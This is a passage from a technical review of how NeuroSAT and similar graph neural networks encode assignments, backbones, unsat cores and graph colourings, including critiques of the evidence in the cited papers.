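Shoham and colleagues take this as a sign that the network needs the encoding of support to succeed. The pattern fits that reading, but success could also produce the encoding. Once the network has found a solution, it stops changing, so its embeddings have time to settle into clean ranges. In a failed run, some clauses are still unsatisfied and continue to disturb the embeddings.

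The researchers also looked for signs that the network recognises backbone variables, which have the same value in every satisfying assignment. They took planted formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses and identified the backbone with a separate algorithm. They then made each formula unsatisfiable by adding one clause that is false when three chosen backbone variables have their required values. In NeuroSAT's embeddings, those three variables moved into the zone that normally indicates no support. When the researchers chose three variables outside the backbone, the formula remained satisfiable and the variables did not move into that zone. They checked about a hundred plots by eye and saw the same pattern in all of them.

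The network may not represent the backbone as such, even though one clause in 15,001 has such a specific effect. Any procedure that tracks unsatisfied clauses would push the three variables in the new clause to change. The conflict disappears if one of them can change its value without leaving many other clauses unsatisfied, which isn't possible if all three are in the backbone.

A similar point applies to a second test, on 100-variable formulas from a public library. Every backbone variable had a z outside the range from −2 to 2 whenever NeuroSAT solved a formula, and at least one had a z inside that range whenever it failed. A backbone variable has the same value in every satisfying assignment, so it must have support in each one, since otherwise flipping it would give another satisfying assignment. The result for solved formulas therefore follows from the encoding of support and doesn't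 require NeuroSAT to represent the backbone separately.

### Simpler networks that do much the same

If NeuroSAT's procedure is as simple as this account suggests, a simpler network should be able to run it. Shoham and colleagues built two. In one, they replaced the LSTMs with a plain recurrent network and retrained it on yes/no labels. In the other, they also removed the clauses' memory, so that an iteration reduces to

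C ← tanh(A · G · L)

L ← tanh(B · Gᵀ · C + D · (L − Flip(L)))

where G is the table of which literals appear in which clauses, and A, B and D stand for learned linear maps applied to each embedding. This network has 91% fewer weights than NeuroSAT. The term L − Flip(L) is the difference between a literal's embedding and its negation's, so it pushes the two in opposite directions.

The researchers couldn't train this smallest network on yes/no labels, but they could train it to imitate NeuroSAT's embeddings. They used learned linear maps to compress both networks' embeddings from 128 numbers to 64. The loss was the squared difference between the compressed versions over 50 iterations, since matching all 128 numbers didn't work.

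The paper describes the simplified networks as equally accurate, but the detailed results in its appendix don't support this. The table shows the percentage of random formulas solved.

| Density | NeuroSAT | Plain recurrent network | Smallest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100 | 96 | 75 |
| 4.0 | 67 | 70 | 45 |
| 4.1 | 48 | 32 | 32 |
| 4.2 | 58 | 63 | 23 |
| 4.25 | 43 | 26 | 16 |

The smallest network is a useful simplified model of NeuroSAT because it still solves nearly all the planted formulas and its embeddings encode an assignment and support in much the same way as NeuroSAT's. It can't replace NeuroSAT because it does clearly worse on hard formulas, so it has lost something that matters there.

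It also shows that a network can be capable of running a search procedure that yes/no training fails to find. It is less clear that this design can't be trained on yes/no answers, because such training is fragile. Mojžíšek and colleagues could not train a plain recurrent network with the literal-clause design and attributed this to its sensitivity to training settings, whereas Shoham and colleagues trained a similar network.

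### Before the switch to yes

In 2018, Selsam and colleagues were unsure whether NeuroSAT provides any useful information before it finds a satisfying assignment. Their plots showed no clusters until the network switched its answer to yes, but Shoham and colleagues could read an assignment after one iteration.

The two observations are compatible, because those plots were coloured by the final assignment. An earlier candidate can be clear in the embeddings and still differ from the final assignment in enough variables to mix the colours. The directions also differ, because Shoham and colleagues averaged over hundreds of iterations on many large formulas instead of using a single run.

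Li, Guo and Si (2023) provide more direct evidence in *G4SATBench*, a benchmark of graph neural networks for SAT. They trained NeuroSAT's architecture on yes/no labels, this time with random starting embeddings, and applied the clustering readout after every iteration. Early on, many variables in the candidate assignment changed between iterations, and the number of unsatisfied clauses fell sharply. Later, the changes were small. Networks trained to produce assignments behaved the same way.

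The candidates in unsuccessful runs can be very close to satisfying the formula. The version of NeuroSAT that Mojžíšek and colleagues trained on yes/no labels left an average of 1.27 clauses unsatisfied on satisfiable 40-variable formulas, compared with about 22 for random assignments. Since it solved 59.2% of these formulas completely, it left an average of about three of the roughly 230 clauses unsatisfied in the others.

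So the embeddings do contain information before the switch, but it may not help a conventional solver, which was the use Selsam and colleagues had in mind when they expressed doubt in 2018. An assignment that violates only a few clauses can still be far from every satisfying one, as the distant failures above illustrate. Li and colleagues suggest starting conventional solvers from such assignments, which would be a fair test of that doubt.

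### Greedy search without backtracking

Li and colleagues compare the network's behaviour to GSAT, an older local search method that always flips the variable whose change leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied. The network instead flips many variables at once. It can also reach an assignment that violates a few clauses and then barely change it, whereas GSAT breaks ties at random, which helps it leave such assignments. The original NeuroSAT did not always get stuck this way, since it solved some formulas only after a hundred or more iterations.

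NeuroSAT can make a lot of progress in each iteration because it flips many variables at once. Li and colleagues compared a NeuroSAT trained with the unsupervised loss against Sparrow, a strong local search solver that they limited to 32 flips. On formulas with 40 to 200 variables from Selsam's generator, the network solved 37% of the satisfiable ones and Sparrow solved under 2%. The limit severely handicapped Sparrow, because a random starting assignment for 200 variables may need far more than 32 changes. Without the limit, Sparrow solved every satisfiable formula in the benchmark, taking about a hundredth of a second for each.

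Li and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned anything like backtracking search. When a modern backtracking solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause ruling out that combination. These learned clauses follow from the original formula, so they don't change which assignments satisfy it, but they keep the solver from trying the same combination again. Li and colleagues added up to 1,000 of them to each formula, so that backtracking could solve it within a few steps.

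A network that had learned a similar procedure should also have found the formulas with extra clauses easy. On the formulas with 40 to 200 variables, NeuroSAT trained on ordinary formulas reached only 84.6% accuracy with the extra clauses, compared with 78% without them. On random three-literal formulas of medium size, the extra clauses made no difference. Networks trained on the augmented formulas did much better, at 97% to 100%, so the architecture can use the added clauses when it is trained on formulas that contain them. The caption of the results table swaps the networks trained with and without learned clauses, but the discussion and the other results support this reading.

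The researchers then tried to teach the networks this kind of reasoning by first training them to give a formula and its augmented version similar representations. This changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. The test is indirect, since a network might backtrack in a way that doesn't benefit from another solver's clauses, but nothing in the iteration-by-iteration results looks like backtracking either.

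### Continuous optimisation

*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) describes the same behaviour in terms of continuous optimisation. It compares NeuroSAT to a semidefinite relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Semidefinite relaxations are a standard way of finding approximate solutions to hard discrete problems.

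To construct the relaxation, give every variable xi a number yi that is either 1 or −1, and add a number y0 that represents "true". The variable is true if yi equals y0. The clause (x1 or not x2) then has the score

1 − (1 − y0·y1)/2 × (1 + y0·y2)/2 = (3 + y0·y1 − y0·y2 + y1·y2)/4

which is 0 if x1 is false and x2 is true, and 1 otherwise. The relaxation replaces each number with a vector of length 1, and each product with an inner product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For clauses of at most two literals, an algorithm can maximise the total score efficiently. It then rounds the result by setting a variable to true if its vector has a positive inner product with y0.

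Unlike single numbers, vectors can record a relationship between two variables before either has a truth value. Suppose y1 and y2 point in the same direction, perpendicular to y0. Neither x1 nor x2 has a truth value yet, but the score is (3 + 0 − 0 + 1)/4 = 1, because the clause holds whenever x1 and x2 are equal.

Hůla and colleagues tested the comparison on a smaller NeuroSAT with 16-dimensional embeddings, which reached the same 85% accuracy as the original. They ran it on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause and computed the relaxation's total score from the embeddings after every iteration. NeuroSAT has no explicit vector for "true", so they used the average embedding of the literals that ended up true. The score rose over the run and levelled off somewhat below the value a semidefinite solver reached. When they started such a solver from the final embeddings,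 the gap closed in most cases, mainly through changes in the inner products with y0, the relaxation's vector for "true". Much of the gap therefore probably came from their estimate of that vector.

The relaxation account predicts a rising score, but almost any procedure that gradually improves an assignment, including WalkSAT, would also raise it. Formulas with two-literal clauses are also an easy special case with fast exact algorithms, while the clauses in NeuroSAT's training formulas averaged over four literals.

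Other results of theirs show more about the embeddings themselves:

- They removed the voting layer and answered yes whenever the literals formed sufficiently distinct clusters. This was right 85% of the time, the same as with the votes.
- Literals that end up true have similar embeddings across different formulas, as do those that end up false. A readout can therefore tell which cluster is "true" without trying both labellings.
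- Different random starting embeddings often lead to different solutions of the same formula. With one start the network solved 80% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas, and with 32 starts it solved 89%.

The researchers also ran belief propagation, a classical message-passing method that estimates how often each variable is true among all satisfying assignments. It solved 42% of the same formulas, while the network solved 80% with one start, so the network is not just running belief propagation. It does not simply carry out the relaxation either. When the researchers directly optimised a similar objective for longer clauses, they got 65% accuracy on the yes/no question, and a network trained on that objective got 73%, both well below NeuroSAT's 85%.

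Mojžíšek and colleagues, a team that includes all three of these researchers, later revised the comparison. A semidefinite relaxation is convex, so it has no local optima to get stuck in. The networks do get stuck and reach different solutions from different starting points, so whatever they optimise can't be convex. The paper's plots of unsatisfied clauses falling over time come from a network trained on assignments rather than yes/no labels, although the results of Li and colleagues suggest that both kinds of network behave alike. The team hopes to derive the network's update rules from an explicit objective but hasn't yet done so.

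### Where the accounts agree, and what remains untested

The two accounts use different terms but describe similar procedures. In both, the network holds a complete candidate assignment and improves it in response to violated clauses, without systematic backtracking. A flip in the WalkSAT account occurs when z, which changes continuously, crosses zero. A variable with little support has a z value close to zero, so a small change is enough to flip it.

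The semidefinite relaxation and WalkSAT accounts differ on how much the extra dimensions matter. If about 90% of the variance lies along one direction, most of the information in the embeddings could fit in one number per variable, leaving little room for the relationships that make a semidefinite relaxation powerful. But directions with little variance can still be important, and the 90% figure is an average over 500 iterations, most of them after the candidate solution has largely settled. The extra dimensions could matter more in the early iterations, which the WalkSAT account doesn't explain.

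Most of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers read assignments and support from ordinary runs. The backbone experiment does intervene by adding a clause, but this changes the formula, not the embeddings. Random starting embeddings change the network's state and affect which solution it finds, but they don't specifically target the assignment or support.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work on NeuroSAT, edited the embeddings during a run to test whether the network's answer depends on the assignment. A researcher could do this by swapping the embeddings and memory vectors of a variable's two literals after the network has found a solution. If the WalkSAT account is right, the network should keep answering yes when the variable has no support, because the new assignment still satisfies every clause. When the variable has high support, the swap breaks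 several clauses at once, so the votes should weaken until the network repairs the assignment.

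## Unsatisfiable formulas: what a no answer rests on

When NeuroSAT answers yes, its embeddings usually contain a satisfying assignment that anyone can check. Researchers have found nothing comparable when it answers no, partly because an unsatisfiable formula has no short witness and partly because of the formulas the network was trained on.

### Proving that no assignment exists

A satisfying assignment is short and quick to check, but a proof of unsatisfiability has to rule out every assignment. The standard method is resolution, which combines a clause containing a variable with one containing its negation. It derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x), where A and B stand for the other literals. This is valid because A must hold if x is false, and B must hold if x is true. A proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true.

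The unsatisfiable three-variable formula from the first section has a five-step proof:

| Step | Clauses combined | Variable removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x1 or x2 or x3) and (x2 or not x3) | x3 | (x1 or x2) |
| 2 | Result of step 1 and (x1 or not x2) | x2 | x1 |
| 3 | (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (x2 or not x3) | x2 | (not x1 or not x3) |
| 4 | Result of step 3 and (x3 or not x1) | x3 | not x1 |
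| 5 | Results of steps 2 and 4 | x1 | empty clause |

Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof, but Selsam notes in his dissertation that the proof may be exponentially longer than the formula. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) mentions a standard hard case, the pigeonhole principle, whose formulas state that *n* pigeons fit into *n* − 1 holes with no two sharing a hole. Other proof systems handle some hard cases better, but most researchers believe that every proof system needs exponentially long proofs for some formulas.

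Proofs of unsatisfiability can be long even for small formulas. In *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (2024), Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues shortened some of a solver's resolution proofs by over 400 steps, for formulas of at most 40 variables. A satisfying assignment for a formula of that size, by contrast, takes at most 40 bits.

A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable may use only some of its clauses. An unsatisfiable subset of the clauses is called an unsat core. For example, if a formula has thousands of clauses and two of them are x1 and not x1, those two form a core and give a one-step proof. But a core is not itself a proof, and Ghanem and colleagues point out that checking that one is unsatisfiable can be as hard as solving the original formula.

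### How much a no from NeuroSAT is worth

A complete SAT solver eventually finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists, while an incomplete one can only find assignments. NeuroSAT behaves like an incomplete solver. Selsam and colleagues report that on an unsatisfiable formula it keeps searching indefinitely and unsystematically, and never reaches high confidence in a no answer.

The network's no is therefore only as reliable as its search for a solution. After a long run on a 40-variable formula, a no is strong evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable, because by then the network would have solved almost any satisfiable formula of that size. With 200 variables, it misses many satisfiable formulas however long it runs, so a no doesn't settle whether the formula is satisfiable. In both cases the evidence is statistical, and judging its strength requires knowing how often the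 network solves similar satisfiable formulas.

### NeuroUNSAT: three contradictions to recognise

Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture, again with one yes/no label per formula, on formulas that had small contradictions built into them. They called the result NeuroUNSAT. The contradictions came from three fixed patterns of three to nine clauses. The smallest states that two pigeons fit into one hole:

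x1 and x2 and (not x1 or not x2)

Here x1 means that the first pigeon is in the hole, and x2 means that the second one is. Another pattern has three pigeons and two holes, which takes six variables and nine clauses. The third is a small example from a textbook by Donald Knuth.

The generator produces each pair of formulas in four steps:

1. It picks a pattern and negates one literal, which makes the pattern satisfiable. Changing x2 to not x2 in the example gives x1 and not x2 and (not x1 or not x2), which is true when only the first pigeon is in the hole.
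2. It adds random clauses over all 40 variables until the whole formula becomes unsatisfiable.
3. It negates one literal in the last clause. The result is the satisfiable formula of the pair.
4. It restores the original literal in the pattern. The result is the unsatisfiable formula.

As in NeuroSAT's training data, the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal, but here that literal always lies in one of three patterns that the network is shown repeatedly.

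NeuroUNSAT classified every test formula correctly and voted no with high confidence when the contradiction was present. When the researchers clustered the literal embeddings as before, the literals of the contradiction formed their own cluster in 98% of cases. The separation also appeared in a formula with 100 variables, where only 6% of the literals belonged to the contradiction.

The same clustering method finds a different object in each network. NeuroSAT's clusters separate each variable from its negation. In NeuroUNSAT's 100-variable example, the contradiction has six variables and the cluster contains 6% of the 200 literals, which is 12, so it includes both literals of each variable in the contradiction. A researcher who looked only for a satisfying assignment in NeuroUNSAT would miss this cluster.

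This result does well on the first two of the three checks. Clustering is too weak to find a contradiction by itself, and the formulas have at most six variables, so trying every assignment (at most 64) is enough to verify one. The evidence on the third check is mixed. The two formulas in a pair differ only inside the pattern, so a network that classifies both correctly must be using the pattern. But this doesn't show that its answer depends on the separation into clusters, and nobody tested that with an intervention.

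The perfect accuracy is little evidence that the network can detect contradictions in general, because the test formulas contained the same three patterns as the training formulas. Selsam and colleagues didn't expect it to recognise other patterns. As far as they knew, it had only memorised a few subgraphs, and they saw no evidence that it had learned a general procedure for proving unsatisfiability.

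### The training data decide what forms

NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT have the same architecture and the same kind of label, so the difference in what they learned must come from the formulas they were trained on. A network that searched for assignments could have done fairly well on NeuroUNSAT's data, but recognising three patterns is easier and gives perfect accuracy. Training on yes/no labels favours whatever internal representation best predicts the label on the training formulas, whether or not that representation encodes a solution.

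Changing the labels has a similar effect. When Selsam and colleagues used one label per literal, for whether any satisfying assignment makes it true, the network made quick but imperfect predictions, without NeuroSAT's sudden switch. These labels don't require the network to settle on an assignment. Consider the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)

The formula has two satisfying assignments, and each of the four literals is true in exactly one of them, so all four labels are yes. But setting both variables to true violates the second clause. Even perfect predictions would therefore not determine which values can be combined to satisfy the formula. The researchers published no figures for this experiment, so it is weaker evidence than NeuroUNSAT.

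### The 2019 argument that such networks may fail

In *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, Chen and Yang (2019) argued that the architecture may be what makes unsatisfiable formulas difficult. Complete solvers change the formula as they work, for example by removing clauses that are already true or adding learned ones. A network like NeuroSAT passes messages over the same graph in every iteration, so they concluded that it can't simulate these solvers.

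They also described a message-passing network that could simulate WalkSAT, the local search method from the previous section. In this network, the embedding of an unsatisfied clause becomes zero. Literals in unsatisfied clauses then receive random messages, and the literal with the largest message swaps embeddings with its negation, which flips the variable.

The first part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a network can ignore a clause without deleting it from the graph. It can mark the clause as satisfied in its embedding, much as Chen and Yang's own WalkSAT construction does. Learned clauses are a more serious obstacle, since a fixed graph has no nodes for them. The second part is idealised. Choosing the largest message in the whole formula takes more than one exchange between neighbours, and a network that could run WalkSAT might not learn to.

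Chen and Yang considered only networks with a fixed graph. They did not claim to have proved that graph neural networks can't handle unsatisfiability, and called this an open issue. They noted that the weakness does little harm on SAT, where a network can answer no whenever its confidence in a yes is low.

The basis for a no answer matters more for formulas that ask whether, for every choice of values for some variables, there are values for the others that make the formula true. A counterexample is a choice of values for the first group that makes the remaining formula unsatisfiable. According to Chen and Yang, networks trained on such problems did no better than guessing. A companion paper, *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (2019), conjectured that current architectures were unlikely to prove unsatisfiability.

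Later evidence supports part of this. In the learned-clause experiments described in the previous section, Li and colleagues found no sign that networks trained on ordinary formulas had learned the method of modern backtracking solvers. Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that message-passing networks can't tell some satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, though this limit applies equally to yes and no answers.

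### NeuroCore: training on contradictions directly

NeuroCore, the simplified network that Selsam and Bjørner built to guide existing solvers, learns from labels that mark which variables belong to an unsat core (*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, 2019). They had only about a thousand unsatisfiable competition problems, so they generated more. They ran a solver on each problem for 60 seconds. If it found a proof of unsatisfiability, they recorded the variables in the clauses that the proof used. If it ran out of time, they split the problem in two by setting a variable to true in one half and false in the other, then tried again on each half. This produced over 150,000 training examples.

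NeuroCore assigns each variable a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. If the core has k variables, the target is 1/k for each of them and zero for the rest. The solver periodically replaces its activity scores with these predictions. Activity scores determine which variable the solver tries next, and they normally reflect how often each variable has been involved in recent contradictions.

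The gains of 10% and 11% on the 2018 competition problems are poor evidence that the predictions helped. When Selsam and Bjørner replaced NeuroCore's scores with random numbers, the modified Glucose solved just as many competition problems. An earlier version of their paper reported that random scores severely hurt performance, but a programming error caused that result. Most or all of the benefit apparently came from resetting the scores now and then.

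The predictions did matter on 303 hard scheduling problems, where Glucose solved 20% more with NeuroCore and 2.5% fewer with random scores. The training data included easier subproblems of these same problems, so the network had trained on similar contradictions. NeuroCore did even better on artificial colouring problems with tiny cores, where passing a solver only the clauses most likely to be in the core could give almost arbitrarily large speedups. Like NeuroUNSAT, NeuroCore works best when contradictions are small or similar to those in the training data.

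Random formulas rarely have small contradictions. Li and colleagues trained seven networks to predict which variables belong to the unsatisfiable core, and on medium-sized random formulas with three literals per clause, all seven scored between 99.6% and 99.7%. These similar scores suggest that nearly every variable is in the core and that the networks simply label them that way. The scarcity of small contradictions may also help explain why NeuroSAT learned to search for assignments, since its training formulas probably contained few of them.

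PASAT, a more recent network, uses NeuroCore's training objective but represents the relation between a variable and its negation more explicitly. In *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) took as many top-ranked variables as the core contains and measured precision as the share that belong to the core. On formulas whose variables form communities, as in many industrial problems, average precision was 24% for NeuroCore and 41% for PASAT. The difference was smaller on formulas from NeuroSAT's generator, where NeuroCore averaged 90% and PASAT 92%.

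Glucose with PASAT's scores solved 15, 7 and 6 more problems than unmodified Glucose on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 competition sets, which have 400 problems each. Given the NeuroCore result, comparing it with Glucose using random scores would better test whether the predictions themselves help.

### A network that writes the proof

NeuRes, built by Ghanem and colleagues, outputs a resolution proof or a satisfying assignment. It starts with message passing much like NeuroSAT's, then scores every pair of clauses. A program applies the resolution rule to the highest-scoring pair and adds the new clause to the graph. Another round of messages updates the embeddings, and the process repeats. Meanwhile, a small output network proposes assignments. The run ends with an empty clause, a satisfying assignment or a timeout, so every yes or no answer comes with an assignment or proof that a program has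 already checked.

NeuRes trained on formulas from NeuroSAT's generator, 8,000 unsatisfiable ones with a solver's proofs and 8,000 satisfiable ones with assignments. On 40-variable test formulas, it produced proofs for 99.6% of the unsatisfiable ones and assignments for 96.8% of the satisfiable ones. NeuroSAT found assignments for 70% of the satisfiable ones and produced no proofs. It trained on millions of formulas, but comparing the number of formulas overstates how much less training data NeuRes needed, because a full proof or assignment contains far more information than a yes/no label.

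An experiment with NeuRes bears on Chen and Yang's point about fixed graphs. NeuRes found proofs for 25% of the unsatisfiable test formulas when it added new clauses to the graph without updating the embeddings of the old ones, and for 95% when it updated all the embeddings after each new clause. A proof step changes which other steps are useful, and the network needs to account for this.

NeuRes also found shorter versions of some of the solver's proofs it was trained on. The researchers used each shorter proof for further training, which reduced the total number of proof steps in the training set by 32%. Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that NeuRes still cannot compete with industrial solvers.

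Apparently no network trained only on yes/no labels has yet constructed general proofs of unsatisfiability in its activations. NeuRes was trained on complete proofs and stores each derived clause in a new node. NeuroSAT has a fixed set of nodes, so any information it computed about why a 40-variable formula is unsatisfiable would have to be stored in the embeddings and memory vectors of 80 literals and about 200 clauses.

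## Graph colouring and tour networks: partial solutions

After NeuroSAT, a group in Brazil trained similar networks on two other hard problems, graph colouring and the travelling salesperson problem, again with yes/no labels. Clusters of the colouring network's embeddings contain fewer conflicts than random groups, but they almost never form a valid colouring. Apparently nobody has extracted a tour from the travelling salesperson network.

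### Vertices, colours and one extra edge

The colouring network of Lemos and colleagues takes a graph and a number of colours, and keeps an embedding of 64 numbers for each vertex and each colour. In each iteration, vertices exchange messages with their neighbours and with all the colours, since any vertex might need any colour. After 32 iterations, the vertices vote as NeuroSAT's literals do.

All vertices start with the same learned embedding, while each colour starts with a random one, which distinguishes it from the other colours. Every vertex receives the same sum of messages from all the colours, so any difference between two vertices has to come from the graph.

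The square from the first section, with corners A, B, C and D and a diagonal from A to C, shows a problem with this design. A and C are in equivalent positions because each is joined to all the other corners. Their embeddings therefore stay identical, but a valid colouring must give them different colours because they are adjacent. Large random graphs rarely have such exact symmetry, but adjacent vertices with similar surroundings will still tend to have similar embeddings, which is the opposite of what a colouring requires. NeuroSAT has less of this problem because a variable and its negation usually appear in different numbers of clauses, so their embeddings diverge from the start.

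For training, Lemos and colleagues generated random graphs with 40 to 60 vertices that needed between three and seven colours. They added edges to each graph until a solver could no longer colour it with the chosen number of colours. The last colourable graph and the first uncolourable one formed a training pair, with the same number of colours for both. With three colours, the square without an edge from B to D and the square with that edge would be such a pair.

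The training set had 65,536 graphs, half of them colourable. Lemos and colleagues stopped training when the network's accuracy reached 82%, averaged over 128 batches. This is a good result for graphs that differ by one edge, but it was measured on training batches, not on a separate test set.

They also used the network to estimate how many colours a graph needs, by raising the number from two until it output yes. On 4,096 new random graphs, the estimate was off by 0.25 colours on average, compared with 0.29 for Tabucol, a classical local search method, and 1.55 for a simple greedy method. However, the network's estimate can be too low, while the classical methods never give too few colours because they produce an actual colouring each time.

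It did so often on a public benchmark of 20 graphs, many of which were larger than the training graphs or needed more colours. Its estimate was too low for nine of the 20. It answered yes to six colours for one graph that needs nine, so it can't have based that answer on a valid colouring. Skenderi and colleagues cite such errors in earlier work as a reason to compare methods only by the solutions they produce.

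### Reading colours from the embeddings

To look for colourings, Lemos and colleagues took 1,024 test graphs for which the network correctly answered yes when given the smallest sufficient number of colours. They used k-means to sort the vertex embeddings into that many clusters and treated each cluster as a colour. For a cluster of m vertices, they computed

conflict ratio = adjacent pairs in the cluster / (m(m − 1)/2)

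and then averaged over the clusters. A valid colouring has a ratio of zero.

Clustering the embeddings gave a valid colouring for only three of the 1,024 graphs (0.3%), although the abstract says it can yield "constructive solutions". By comparison, NeuroSAT's readout recovered assignments for 70% of satisfiable formulas. The average conflict ratio was below 5% for graphs that needed three colours and about 30% for those that needed seven.

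A ratio of 5% could mean that roughly one edge in six is in conflict, which is not close to a solution. Dividing 50 vertices into three nearly equal groups puts 392 pairs of vertices in the same group, and 5% of those is about 20 conflicts. A three-colour graph of this size has only about 120 edges.

### A random baseline

Lemos and colleagues don't report how random groups would score, but we can estimate it. In a random group, the chance that two vertices are adjacent equals the graph's edge density, the share of all possible edges that are present. The expected conflict ratio therefore equals the edge density.

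The training method produces graphs close to the point at which colourings stop existing. Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007), in *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, calculated the average number of neighbours per vertex at which this happens in very large random graphs. In a graph with 50 vertices, each vertex has 49 possible neighbours, so dividing this average by 49 gives the density.

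| Colours | Neighbours per vertex at the threshold | Estimated ratio for random groups | Ratio for the network's clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.687 | 4.687 / 49 = 9.6% | under 5% |
| 7 | 24.455 | 24.455 / 49 = 49.9% | about 30% |

The estimate for seven colours is probably too high, because the threshold applies to very large graphs. However we divide 50 vertices among seven colours, at least 154 pairs share a colour. At a density of 50%, the chance that none of those pairs is adjacent is at most 2^−154. There are 7^50 ways to assign the colours, so the expected number of valid colourings is at most

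7^50 × 2^−154 ≈ 0.0001

Almost no graph of this size and density has a seven-colouring, so the test graphs must have been sparser. A density of about 40% is a more realistic guess.

On these estimates, the clusters have about half as many conflicts as random groups for three colours and about a quarter fewer for seven, so the embeddings contain some information about which vertices could share a colour. The three valid colourings are further evidence of this, since a random grouping of a 50-vertex, three-colour graph would be valid with a probability of only about 10^−17. But for the most part, the clusters separate neighbours only roughly, and they do so less well as the number of colours grows.

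The ratio may also make the clusters look slightly better than they are. A cluster with only one vertex has no pairs and so no conflicts, and k-means can produce very uneven clusters. Counting conflicting edges in the whole graph would avoid this.

### Does a low conflict ratio produce the yes?

Lemos and colleagues suggest that the network searches for a grouping with few conflicts and answers yes once the number of conflicts falls below some threshold. They found a correlation of −0.6 between the number of conflicts and the network's confidence in a yes. The underestimates on the benchmark graphs also fit this explanation, because a network that answers yes despite some conflicts would sometimes accept too few colours.

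The correlation appears to cover all the graphs together, which would make it weaker evidence than it seems. Graphs that need more colours are denser and have more conflicts. If the network is also less confident about them, the correlation could arise without any link between the clusters and the answer.

They also present three colourable graphs that need four colours:

| Conflict ratio of the clusters | Network's probability of yes |
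|---|---|
| 28.9% | 6.3% |
| 19.2% | 61.2% |
| 7.9% | high |

The order matches what the threshold account predicts. But the network answered no at 28.9% here, while its yes answers for seven-colour graphs had an average ratio of about 30%, so any threshold would have to depend on the number of colours. The random baseline for four colours is also about 18% (8.901 / 49), so the second graph's clusters were no better than random groups, yet the network answered yes. The first graph's clusters were worse than random.

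The training pairs raise a more serious difficulty. If the 82% accuracy holds across complete pairs, the network must have answered both members correctly in at least 64% of them, because each remaining pair contributes at most one correct answer. In most pairs, then, a single extra edge changed the answer from yes to no. If the clusters stayed the same, that edge would add at most one conflict to the roughly 20 that a three-colour graph might already have, so a threshold on the number of conflicts could hardly separate the pairs this reliably.

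The extra edge might instead disrupt the embeddings as a whole, so that the clusters never form properly in the uncolourable graph. Or the embeddings might contain a better colouring in some other form that k-means misses. The network could also base its answer on a different property of the graph. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the clusters for both members of each pair and alter the embeddings of a few vertices to see whether the vote changes. Lemos and colleagues did neither, so the clusters fail the correctness check, and whether the answer depends on them remains untested.

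### Networks trained to reduce conflicts

Later colouring networks mostly optimise the colouring itself. In *Graph Coloring with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, Schuetz, Brubaker and colleagues (2022) had the network output a probability for each colour at each vertex. If p_i is the list of probabilities for vertex i, the loss is

L = sum of p_i · p_j over all edges (i, j)

Each term is the chance that the two ends of an edge get the same colour if we draw their colours independently. With probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) at one end and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) at the other, that chance is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.17. After training, each vertex takes its most probable colour, so no clustering is needed.

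This loss penalises every conflicting edge separately, whereas a yes/no label does not show where a conflict is. The vertices also start with different random embeddings, which avoids the symmetry problem. However, Schuetz and colleagues train a new network for every graph, so their method is closer to an optimiser for a single graph than to a network that has learned to colour graphs in general. Training each network took one to eight hours with the better of their two designs.

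In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, Oarga and Du (2025) retrained the yes/no network on about 900 graphs, again stopping at 82% accuracy, and counted the conflicts in its colourings. They compared it with their own method, which learns to colour single edges correctly and then combines the edge constraints over a whole graph.

The table gives the number of conflicting edges on some graphs that both papers used. The random figures are estimates based on each edge being in conflict with probability one divided by the number of colours. The "myciel" graphs contain no triangles but need many colours. The "queen" graphs join chessboard squares that a queen can move between. The "jean" and "anna" graphs join characters who meet in *Les Misérables* and *Anna Karenina*.

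| Graph | Edges | Colours | Random colouring | Retrained yes/no network | Edge-by-edge method | Network trained on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myciel5 | 236 | 6 | 39 | 42 | 26 | 0 |
| myciel6 | 755 | 7 | 108 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| queen7-7 | 476 | 7 | 68 | 216 | 64 | 0 |
| queen8-12 | 1,368 | 12 | 114 | 408 | 96 | 0 |
| jean | 254 | 10 | 25 | 206 | 14 | 0 |
| anna | 493 | 11 | 45 | 110 | 34 | 0 |

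The retrained yes/no network did about as well as random colouring on the myciel graphs and far worse on the others. On random graphs with 81 to 99 vertices, it averaged 54 conflicts, within the 48 to 75 that random colouring would give. The edge-by-edge method beats the yes/no network on every graph in the table, but on queen7-7 it is barely better than random colouring.

A network can do worse than chance if it gives neighbours similar embeddings, as the symmetry argument suggests it might. The most extreme case is a complete graph, in which all vertices are adjacent and equivalent, and each needs its own colour. The retrained network averaged 30 conflicts on complete graphs with eight to twelve vertices, compared with about 4.5 expected from random colouring.

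These results are weaker evidence about the original network, which was trained on over 70 times as many graphs. Oarga and Du also don't explain how they obtained colourings from the yes/no network, and a poor readout could have caused some of the conflicts.

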